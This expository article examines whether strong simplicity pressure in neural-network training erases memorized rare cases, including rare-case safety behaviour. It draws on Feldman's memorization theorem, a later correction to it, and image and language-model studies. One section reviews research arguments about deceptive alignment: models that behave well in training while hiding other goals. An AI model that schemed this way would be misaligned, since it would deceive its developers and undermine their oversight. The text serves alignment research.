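# What strong simplicity pressure costs on rare cases: long-tail memorization, exceptions and safety behaviour

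## Simplicity pressure and the worry about rare cases

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are on the training data. Very many settings of the weights usually give a low loss, and some of them produce simpler models than others. Simplicity pressure is anything added to training that penalizes complexity, so that of two models with about the same loss, the simpler one tends to win. Most large language models already train under a mild form of it, and *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) lists GPT-3, Chinchilla and LLaMA among them. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have asked whether such pressure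 could also keep hidden goals out of a model. But the pressure might make the model worse at handling rare cases, such as an odd word, an unusual photograph, or a harmful request in a form that hardly ever came up in training.

### Charging a model for complexity

The commonest recipe adds a second term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of the text. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure, and *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) notes that people usually pick it by trial. The squared term pushes every weight toward zero and pushes large weights hardest, so a weight stays large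 only if shrinking it would raise the cross-entropy by more than it would lower the penalty.

Programmers more often apply the pressure as a rule for each training step, weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, start from a version that dates to 1988: multiply every weight by a number slightly below one, then make the usual correction from the data. For plain gradient descent this does exactly what the squared penalty does, once one rescales the coefficient by the learning rate (the size of each step). For Adam, a popular training algorithm, it does not. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, a gradient being the slope of the loss as the weight changes. A squared penalty that passes through Adam undergoes the same division, and the weights with the largest gradients then shrink less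 than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter took the shrinkage out of the division and called the result AdamW:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

The middle term is Adam's ordinary update, where $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is the decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at every step, regardless of the data.

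*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ for large language models, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common setting. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step removes a hundred-thousandth of each weight. Over 100,000 steps, a weight that received no other update would fall to about 37 percent of its starting size. Consistent with this, Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best decay setting gets smaller as the run gets longer. A weight that serves only a few training examples gets updates from the data on only a few steps, but decay shrinks it on every step. Adam's division partly makes up for this by enlarging updates where past gradients have been small, so it is hard to predict from the formula alone what will happen to a rare case.

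The size of the weights is only a rough stand-in for complexity. Description length is a more literal measure: the number of bits needed to write down a model together with the data it fails to predict. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimize as

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the model in bits and $|D:H|$ the length of the data for someone who already has the model. An outcome to which the model gave probability one half costs one bit, an outcome at 1 in 1,024 costs ten, and an outcome the model was sure of costs nothing. So the second term is in effect a bill for errors, and it equals the cross-entropy loss summed over the data. Minimizing the model's bits alone yields small models that fit badly, and minimizing the error bits alone yields bloated ones that have stored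 the accidents of the training set. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) explains the sum as a way to land in between.

Weight decay and pressure towards short descriptions can favour different weights. Abudy and colleagues compare 0.1 and 0.02234. Weight decay favours 0.02234 because it is smaller. Their code stores weights as fractions, and 0.1 has the shorter description because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000. A tiny weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits, and weight decay barely penalises that information.

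To test whether the choice of penalty matters, the researchers took small networks that solve toy languages exactly, such as strings of matching brackets or a tiny fragment of English, and let a search procedure alter them under different penalties. On the English fragment, the test loss ended 2 percent above the best possible value under description length and 21 percent above it under squared weights. The experiment could not have exposed a cost to rare cases, because these languages have no exceptions to store. Gradient descent, the method used to train all large models, cannot minimize description length directly because the bit count has no usable slope, so the researchers had to breed and select networks instead. In practice, simplicity pressure on large models takes the form of weight decay.

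In the coding scheme of *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, each extra unit in a small network adds 80 bits to the model, however large the training set, while the error bits add up over examples. An extra unit is therefore worth having only if it saves more than 80 bits of error in total. A unit that helps with a common case can soon reach that total through small savings on many examples, but one that helps with a case seen only once must save more than 80 bits on that single example.

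### The long tail

How much this matters depends on how much of the world is rare. Language is the standard example. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, holds that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank:

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r}$$

The second most common word turns up about half as often as the most common, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. If a vocabulary of 32,000 words followed this pattern exactly, the top hundred words would make up 47 percent of all running text. Each word after the first thousand would account for less than one word in 10,000, but together these words would make up nearly a third of the text. Many kinds of cases like these, each rare but together a large share of the data, are called a long tail.

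Real text is at least as lopsided. Pinto and colleagues split 25,000 film reviews into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Tokens in the most common group each appeared as the next token roughly 20,000 to 59,000 times, while those in the rarest group appeared one to three times. One review they reprint uses the word "mullet", which most film reviews don't need.

The same pattern appears outside language, where the rare cases are not always rare words or rare categories. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, complain that researchers fail to distinguish between categories with few examples, atypical but valid members of an ordinary category, and noise such as wrong labels. An ordinary category may contain many subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples such as photographs of one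 bird species from one angle. The training set may hold just one example of some subpopulations, called a singleton. During training, a singleton looks much like a labelling mistake because each is one example that disagrees with its neighbours, and a simplicity penalty discourages storing either one equally. Li and colleagues point to a parallel in privacy research, where methods that stop a model from storing noise also make it drop atypical examples it needs.

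### Why alignment researchers care about simplicity

In deceptive alignment, or scheming, a model behaves well in training because it has some other goal and good behaviour helps that goal survive. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that such a model acts the same throughout training as one that really has the intended goal. Which of them training produces therefore depends on the inductive biases of the training process, its tendencies to favour one solution when several fit the data equally well. His small-scale example is a network that learns to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. Either shape or colour would be enough to separate them, but swapping the colours shows that the network uses colour.

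The hope is that a bias toward simplicity would favour the intended goal, because a model that just does what its developers want needs no second goal and no plan for concealing it. The forum post *Deception I ain't got time for that* adds that simple functions which fit the training data tend to work well on new data too, so the bias should select models that are good, not just ones that look good. But the same post warns that simple programs may be more likely to be deceptive, and Hubinger makes that case at length. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal, and he assumes that honest and deceptive models need the same picture and procedure. The honest model's goal must then spell out everything the developers want, or at least point to it correctly. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and work out that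 it should play along for now. Its advantage grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated. Robert Kirk objected, in a comment under the talk, that a model cannot play along without a full representation of what the developers want, and that an honest model's goal could point to that representation with about the same complexity.

Both sides may be arguing over a very small difference, which Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate in *Scheming AIs* (2023). If a model holds $2^{50}$ concepts, it can label each with 50 bits, so pointing to the intended goal should take at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest goal. At one parameter (another name for a weight) per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith offers this as an intuition, not a proof, and adds that the reasoning a schemer needs, such as judging when to defect, might also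 take up parameters. Hubinger says it is unclear whether the gap is nearer ten bits or 10,000. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* flatly rejects the related claim that schemers are likely because so many different goals could lead to scheming.

If two models had exactly the same loss, even the lightest penalty on parameter count would in principle favour the smaller one. But real training runs are noisy and finite, so a difference as small as 50 parameters could easily have no effect. A penalty strong enough to make those 50 parameters matter would also discourage anything else that takes 50 parameters and seldom reduces the loss, such as a memorized rare case.

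### The argument in four steps

The worry about safety behaviour depends on the steps below. Each could be false, and each is listed with the kind of evidence that would refute it.

1. Accuracy on long-tailed data needs memorized rare cases. A model memorizes a label, in the sense that matters here, when it gets a training example right only because that example was in the training set. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has proved that under certain assumptions no learner can reach the best accuracy without doing this. A model that memorized nothing and still handled new rare cases as well as one that did would refute the step for real data. So would a tail that proved to be mostly noise, since storing noise helps with nothing new.

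2. Strong simplicity pressure removes rare cases first. Storing a case costs about the same however often it occurs, while the saving in loss grows with each occurrence, so there should be a frequency threshold, a number of training occurrences below which a penalized model is better off not learning the case. The step fails if common and rare cases get worse together as the penalty rises. It also fails if the penalty strips out dead weight to begin with and reaches the rare cases only at strengths that wreck the whole model.

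3. Models store the safe handling of unusual requests as rare cases. By rare-case safety behaviour is meant the right response to a safety-relevant request of a kind that seldom appears in training. Sometimes that response is a refusal, when a harmful request arrives in an odd disguise. Sometimes it is an ordinary answer, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen program, and declining would be over-refusal: turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Perhaps the model has one general rule that covers all of these, and perhaps it has a rule plus a collection of exceptions, cases whose correct answer differs from what the rule gives. To refute the step, one could train a model on the common kinds of harmful request, hold back the unusual kinds, and find that it responds correctly to those as well.

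4. So rare-case safety behaviour would be among the first things that strong pressure removes. Steps 2 and 3 carry this conclusion, and step 1 adds that the loss would be a real one and not a clearing-out of noise. The conclusion could fail even if everything before it held, because a great many things are as rare as an unusual harmful request, and a penalty might take those first. Developers may train safety last, or count mistakes on it more heavily than other mistakes. The direct test is to raise the pressure gradually and compare unusual safety-relevant requests with other cases that are equally rare in training. If correct handling of the requests outlasts the rest, the conclusion is wrong.

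## Why accuracy on a long tail needs memorization

The first step of the argument rests on a theorem in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The paper attributes memorization in neural networks to the long tail. These networks typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new examples right. Large datasets always contain some wrong labels and atypical examples, so a model can only score that high on its training data by fitting those too. Standard learning theory treats this as a fault that a well-tuned simplicity penalty should fix.

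### Label memorization

To find out whether a model has memorized the label of one training example, train it with the example in the training set and again without it. Feldman defines label memorization as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ is the example, $y_i$ is its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so each probability is over the models $h$ that training might produce. Suppose a photograph of an unusual bird gets the right label in 95 percent of the runs that include it and in 10 percent of the runs that leave it out. Its score is the difference, 0.85. A photograph of an ordinary pigeon might get the right label 99 percent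 of the time either way, so its score is zero. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed level such as 0.5.

The average memorization score over a training set is, in expectation, almost exactly the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A network that gets every training example right and 70 percent of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.3. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish memorization from overfitting, which is how people often interpret such a gap. Overfitting means performance on new data gets worse as training goes on, while memorizing particular examples can improve it.

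### The theorem

Feldman reduces the problem to frequencies and labels. The world contains $N$ kinds of thing, which stand for subpopulations, and each kind has one correct label. A learner, which can be any training procedure, gets $n$ random labelled examples and must then label a new random example from the same world. In the hardest version, the labels follow no pattern, so seeing one kind gives no information about another kind's label.

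The learner also has no advance information about which kinds are common. Each kind gets a number picked at random from a list of $N$ numbers, and these are rescaled to add up to one, which gives the frequencies. The learner may have the list, but it can estimate how common a particular kind is only from the training set. If all the labels are correct, the best strategy is to repeat the observed label for every kind in the training set and give the most probable label for every other kind. Its error, opt, can be high because some kinds never appear in training.

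Theorem 2.3 in Feldman's paper gives the cost of departing from this strategy:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\cdot\mathrm{errn}_S(A,\ell)\right]$$

The term $\mathrm{errn}_S(A,\ell)$ counts the kinds that appeared exactly $\ell$ times in training and that the trained model still gets wrong. The coefficient $\tau_\ell$ is the expected true frequency of a kind, given that it appeared $\ell$ times:

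$$\tau_\ell=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}$$

A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears $\ell$ times in $n$ draws with probability proportional to $\alpha^\ell(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}$. So the fraction is an average of the possible frequencies that gives more weight to those that make the observed count more likely.

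The proof adds up the learner's expected error over all kinds. Because the model sets frequencies and labels independently, each kind's expected contribution, given the training set, is the learner's chance of mislabelling it times its expected frequency. The best strategy makes no errors on kinds that appeared in the training set, and no learner can do better than it on kinds that didn't. A learner's expected error therefore exceeds the best strategy's by at least the sum of these contributions over the kinds in the training set. Feldman then replaces each expected frequency in that sum with $\tau_\ell$, on the grounds that it depends only on how often the kind itself appeared.

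### A mistake in the proof

*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, October 2026) showed that this last replacement is wrong in general. The learner sees how often every kind appeared, and because the frequencies add up to one, the counts of the other kinds also carry information about this one.

Their smallest counterexample has three kinds, three training examples and the list 1/4, 1/4, 1/2. The expected frequency of a kind that appeared once is 0.3317 if the other counts are ignored, but 0.3302 if another kind appeared twice. A learner whose only error is to mislabel the singleton whenever the counts are one, two and zero loses 0.3302 each time, but the theorem requires a loss of at least 0.3317. The figures can be checked by hand because there are only eight combinations of frequencies to add up.

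The gap is tiny here, but Assylbekov and Takhanov also built a series of cases in which it grows exponentially with the size of the training set. With 32 examples, where one of the three kinds has appeared 31 times and another once, the theorem's coefficient is about 1,235 times too large. The kind seen once must be extremely rare because another kind dominates the sample, but the coefficient still allows for all three being equally common. Such a training set comes up only about once in 2,300 draws. The series also needs a new list of frequencies for each sample size, and both the true and predicted losses shrink to zero as the training set grows.

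Replacing $\tau_\ell$ with the expected frequency given the whole training set repairs the bound, which then holds for every learner and every way of setting the frequencies. The repaired bound is harder to evaluate for a long tail, and Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open whether the conclusions about Zipf's law hold for all learners. They do prove that the expected total frequency of all singletons equals $\tau_1$ times their expected number. So a learner whose error rate on singletons doesn't depend on the rest of the training set loses at least as much as the original theorem predicts. A learner can lose less only if its errors are concentrated in training sets where the singletons are unusually rare. A simplicity penalty that discouraged storing each singleton by the same amount would produce a nearly constant error rate, so the flaw in the original theorem has a limited effect on step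 1.

### The price under Zipf's law

Feldman's worked example has 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. The coefficient $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so each singleton the model gets wrong adds about one in 106,000 to its error. But together, the singletons' kinds make up about 8 percent of future cases. If there are ten equally common labels with no pattern, a learner that guesses on singletons instead of memorizing them gets nine in ten of them wrong. This raises its error by about 7 percentage points, from the best possible 15 percent to 22. The best possible error is about 15 percent because roughly 17 percent of future cases belong to kinds that never appeared in training. With only two labels, guessing on singletons adds about 4 points to a best possible 8.5 percent.

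A learner that guesses on every singleton is wrong at the same rate in every training set, so these figures survive the correction.

In practice, simplicity pressure would rarely rule out all memorization. Whether a penalized learner stores a label depends on the tradeoff between error and complexity described earlier, and Feldman models the outcome as a ceiling on the memorization score. The table gives his figures for a ceiling of 0.5, with ten labels and Zipf frequencies. He calculates them with the same coefficient $\tau_1$, so they also depend on the assumption that errors fall evenly across singletons.

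| Kinds | Training examples | Best possible error | Added by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the 60,000 examples in the first two rows came from two groups of people in one dataset, the same ceiling would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one.

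### Useful singletons, outliers and wrong labels

Memorizing a singleton improves accuracy only if its kind comes up again. Feldman separates atypical kinds, with frequencies around $1/n$, from outliers, which are so rare that the model will probably never see another. Either can appear exactly once in a training set, and the data then provide no way to tell them apart.

He illustrates this with a world in which half the data come from $n/2$ kinds of frequency $1/n$ and the other half from $n^2/2$ kinds of frequency $1/n^2$. By a simple count, only about 27 percent of the singletons in such a dataset belong to the more common kinds, which are the ones worth learning. A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore all the outliers, the examples from the rarer kinds, and lose almost no accuracy. But a learner that doesn't know the frequencies and gets half of its training examples wrong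 ends up more than 13 percentage points worse than the best strategy. Such a learner should therefore store all the singletons, even though nearly three in four are useless.

If we used the usual formulas for predicting a model's error on new data to decide how much it should memorize, we would choose to memorize no singletons. These formulas must hold for every data distribution, including one where all the singletons are outliers, so they cannot include any gain from fitting them.

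If a mislabelled photograph belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the others reveal the right label, and memorizing the wrong one can only hurt accuracy. A singleton has no other examples to compare it to. Feldman's version of the theorem for noisy labels multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, which is how much more probable the observed label is than the next most probable one. If errors replace a randomly chosen 20 percent of labels with random ones, the margin is at least 0.8, so memorizing is still the best policy, with a slightly smaller benefit. If the observed label is no more probable than another, the margin is zero and there is no reason to memorize it. The proof of this version also uses the faulty replacement, and Assylbekov and Takhanov note that it needs a new justification.

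Li and colleagues would like a learner to tell atypical singletons (unusual examples that appear only once) from noise. A learner cannot do this in Feldman's model, because the only evidence is the example itself. Outside the model there may be other evidence, such as who supplied a label or whether a second person agrees with it.

### Photographs that never recur

In the basic model, the same item can appear again, but photographs and most sentences do not repeat. If we changed a trained image model's answers on only the exact photographs it was trained on, its error on new photographs would stay the same. So when items do not repeat, fitting the training data has no direct connection to accuracy.

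Feldman restores the connection by assuming coupling. A learner is coupled if its model makes roughly the same predictions on a training example as on the rest of that example's subpopulation. Formally, let $\lambda_\ell$ be a number between 0 and 1 for subpopulations that appeared $\ell$ times. The probabilities of the model's possible answers on the training example and on a fresh member of the same subpopulation may differ by at most $1-\lambda_\ell$, so they are identical when $\lambda_\ell=1$. The theorem then still holds, with each error penalty multiplied by $\lambda_\ell$.

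A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the most similar training item. If the members of each subpopulation resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, one stored bird photograph determines the label of every photograph in its subpopulation, and coupling is perfect. For linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, Feldman proves strong coupling when the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In his example, around $n^2$ input dimensions are enough to guarantee this for $n$ training examples, or 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples. Deep networks may well couple with far fewer dimensions, but Feldman argues for coupling in them by analogy, because their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. He also assumes that subpopulations barely overlap and that all members of one share a label.

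The correction also applies to this version, at least where each subpopulation is a single point. Assylbekov and Takhanov did not analyse coupling for larger subpopulations.

### Where the result has no force

The theorem quantifies the error from failing to fit an example. Fitting the example requires memorization only if its label is hard to work out from the other examples. If a model trained without the example still gets its label right, the memorization score is near zero, however rare the example is. For instance, a rare noun with a regular plural needs no memorization because the rule covers it, but "oxen" does because its form can't be worked out from other nouns.

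Labels can be hard to infer because they are irregular or because they follow a rule that the training procedure fails to find. Feldman gives the extreme case of labels from a pseudorandom function, which a short program can produce but no efficient learner can predict. The need to memorize therefore depends partly on the learner, since one that found the rule would need to store less. If a model has found a rule for handling unusual requests safely, the theorem gives no reason to expect that safe handling needs memorization.

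The other condition is that enough of the data must come from kinds with frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman shows that $\tau_1$ is at least $1/(5n)$ times the share of the data that comes from kinds with frequencies between $1/(3n)$ and $2/n$. With 50,000 examples, those are kinds that make up between one in 150,000 and one in 25,000 cases. If every kind is instead either very common or rarer than $1/(2n^2)$, the dataset could contain a great many singletons, yet ignoring all of them would add at most $1/n$ to the error.

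As the training set grows, $1/n$ shrinks and rarer kinds fall into the critical region. If the number of kinds is fixed, the region eventually empties, which is why five times as much data reduced the accuracy lost from 3.5 to 1.5 points in the table's 5,000-kind rows. Under Zipf's law with at least as many kinds as examples, the accuracy lost by ignoring singletons does not shrink toward zero, because there are always new kinds that the training set barely covers.

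*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the same model trained with and without a regularizer that stops memorization. The training data was ImageNet-LT, an image collection in which some classes deliberately have few pictures. With the regularizer, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes sometimes did better and sometimes did not. This fits the prediction that memorization matters most where data are scarce. But 80 images is far more than one, so either those classes contain many small subpopulations or the regularizer blocks more than the memorization of single labels. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

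### The cost of storing a rare case

A label that picks one of ten classes takes less than four bits to store. But the learner also needs some record of what the label belongs to, and that record may have to be large. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must keep nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including parts irrelevant to the task.

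In one of these problems, an example is a string of $d$ binary values. Each class has fixed values at about $\sqrt{d}$ positions, and the other positions are random. Two members of a class agree at noticeably more positions than two random strings, so a single example is enough to recognize others. But the learner can't tell from one example which positions are fixed, so it has to keep information about all $d$ positions, on the order of $d$ bits, although most of it is useless.

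More examples of the same class would help to separate the fixed positions from the random ones, which reduces how much a model needs to memorize. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) derives how quickly the necessary excess memorization falls. Excess memorization is the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it holds about the class. In the binary problem, it falls as $d/2^{2n}$, where $n$ is now the number of examples of that class, so each extra example divides it by about four. For clusters with a bell-shaped spread around a centre, which may be closer to the way a neural network represents its inputs, it falls only as $d/n$, so ten examples need about a tenth as much as one.

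Their argument depends on how little two examples of a class resemble each other. A model can predict a new example only from what it learned from the training examples. If those share only a small fraction $\rho$ of their information with the new one, the model must store at least $1/\rho$ bits about them for each useful bit about the new example. More training examples raise $\rho$, which lowers this requirement.

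The first section assumed that storing a case takes about the same capacity however often the case occurs. But in the mixtures that Feldman and colleagues analyse, classes with few examples add the most to the excess. A rare kind may therefore take more capacity to store as well as being useful less often, which would make a simplicity penalty weigh further against it. However, these are lower limits on information, and they don't show how many weights a trained network uses for a rare kind.

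The original theorem concerns label memorization, which is different from storing an example in full. Fitting a random label does not, in general, require storing the whole example. The need to memorize in certain problems also does not extend to all learning. The literature review in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) warns against that broader reading, citing work that used random projection, lossy compression and quantization to get useful error guarantees on problems where the standard information-based guarantees had failed.

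### Combining rare features

In Feldman's model, a memorized singleton helps only with later members of its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found that it can also help with examples well outside that subpopulation. They study a linear model, which adds up a contribution from each feature present in an example. A few features are common and the rest form a long tail, and each example contains only a handful.

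Many training examples contain only common features, and these are enough to determine what each common feature contributes. When an example has one rare feature alongside common ones, subtracting the common features' contributions leaves the rare feature's contribution, so the model can learn it from a single example. A model that has learned several rare features this way can predict examples that combine them, even though no training example did. With noisy labels, the error on such a combination grows in proportion to the noise and to the number of rare features in it.

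The experiments testing this idea used small image networks. Each input consisted of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to give the sum of their values. The training data also included ten characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing exactly once. The test inputs contained two of these characters together. Three of the networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results: one added them, one used a single linear layer, and one used a small two-layer network. A fourth mixed the three pictures from its first layer on.

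| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, weight decay 0.5 | Training loss, none / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 | 0.0004 / 0.0245 |
| Linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 | 0.0004 / 0.0505 |
| Two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.0010 / 0.0264 |
| Mixes the pictures | 22.97 | 23.65 | 0.0023 / 0.0375 |

Weight decay barely raised the training loss, but it multiplied the test loss by about 5 to 16 in the three networks that could combine what they had stored. A developer who watched only the training loss could easily miss the damage. Zhou and colleagues compared only two settings, though, and a weight decay of 0.5 is well above the values common for large language models. The table also has no column for test inputs made up only of common digits, so it doesn't show how much of the harm was on rare characters.

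The fourth network did badly with or without weight decay, although it fitted its training data closely. Memorizing the rare characters did not help because the network's design did not let it treat each picture as a separate part. Zhou and colleagues add that memorization can even make a network worse at combining features, for example when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to appear with an unrelated one.

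## What memorized examples are worth in real models

Feldman's theorem quantifies the accuracy lost by failing to memorize, but in an idealized world of kinds and labels. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for the same loss in image classifiers. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes; and ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

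### Estimating memorization and influence

Measuring Feldman's memorization score directly for 50,000 images, with an error of about 0.1 on each, would take around five million training runs, because every image needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the images, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the smaller collections. Any one image is in the training set of about 70 percent of the networks and missing from the rest, so the same networks give a score for every image at once:

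$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}(i)=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k]$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$-th network, $I_k$ is the set of images it trained on, and each probability is a fraction of the networks. For ImageNet, the formula compares roughly 1,400 networks that trained on the image with 600 that did not. The influence of training image $i$ on a test image is how much more often networks get the test image right if they trained on image $i$. The same formula gives this influence when the test image and its label replace $x_i$ and $y_i$.

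These scores are slightly higher than they would be under Feldman's original definition. If the full training set contains only one other image that closely resembles a given image, that other image is also missing from 30 percent of the runs, and in those runs the network has no similar image to learn from.

### What the memorized images contribute

On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Images with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those near zero were ordinary members of their class. Training without the memorized 32 percent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32 percent was removed.

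Removing the memorized images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and removing random images lowered it by 2.6. Several things affect this small gap. The memorized group includes wrong labels, which don't help the model and may harm it. The random group includes about a third of the memorized images, so the comparison is not between memorized and typical images. Feldman and Zhang think most random images are easy ones that add nothing, in which case much of the 2.6-point drop would come from the memorized images among them. Removing an image also removes everything else the network learned from it, such as what fur looks like, so even the 3.4-point drop doesn't measure only the value of the memorized labels. The result does rule out the idea that memorized images are mostly junk, because removing junk would have lowered accuracy less than removing random images.

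If the theory is right, a memorized image should help a model classify a few new images that resemble it and hardly any others. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

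Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, and for this dataset they also retrained networks without the training images in those pairs. Removing these images, at most 2 percent of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for 2.4 of the roughly 2.5 points lost overall. So almost all of the benefit from these training images was on the particular test images that looked like them.

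Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. A model in use would receive fewer near-copies of its training images. But more than 80 percent of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs. MNIST, whose digits vary little, had only 35 pairs.

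Feldman and Zhang discuss a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues in which regularization reduced networks' ability to fit random labels but had little effect on their accuracy when the labels were correct. This suggests that a mild penalty can reduce memorization of useless examples while leaving useful memories mostly intact. However, the regularized networks still fitted nearly all the correctly labelled training data and a good share of the random labels, so the study provides little evidence about penalties strong enough to stop memorization.

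### Training that limits memorization by design

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that training would have produced much the same model without any single example. Its purpose is to protect the people in the data, but it also caps memorization directly. In its strict form, for any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S^{\setminus i})\in E]$$

and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. If $E$ is the set of models that label example $i$ correctly, the two inequalities together limit its memorization score to $(e^\varepsilon-1)/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. That is 0.46 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.05 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, but more than 0.99 for $\varepsilon=8$, where the guarantee hardly restricts memorization.

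The limit is tightest for the rarest kinds. If there are ten equally common labels, a model with no examples of a kind guesses its label correctly 10 percent of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$, a single example can raise that to at most 27 percent. Each further example loosens the limit by another factor of $e$, so two examples allow at most 74 percent and three at most 96 percent. For a kind with hundreds of examples, the guarantee itself does not limit accuracy.

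In practice the usual private training method reduces accuracy by more than this. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so an update that only one example supports may disappear into the noise while an update that thousands share does not. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that private training reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups. Feldman and Zhang cite this result and expect the same of other techniques that limit memorization, including methods for making models smaller.

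Weight decay and description-length penalties let a model store an example if doing so reduces its error enough, whereas private training limits each example's effect no matter how much the model would gain from it.

### Recitation, recall and unusual cases

In language models, people use the word "memorization" for at least three abilities, and a penalty might affect each of them differently.

Verbatim recitation means continuing a passage from the training data word for word. Rare-fact recall means giving information that few training documents contain, in whatever wording the question calls for. Fitting an unusual case means responding correctly to an input that the model's general rules would get wrong, such as the plural of "ox". Fitting unusual cases is closest to Feldman's label memorization and to the safety question, because an odd harmful request needs the right kind of response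 and seldom requires reciting a stored passage.

The three can occur separately. A model can know that Dante was born in Florence without being able to recite any sentence about him. It can also produce a training passage that it never stored. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking for 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic will reproduce the answer whether or not it saw the question in training.

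### Rare facts

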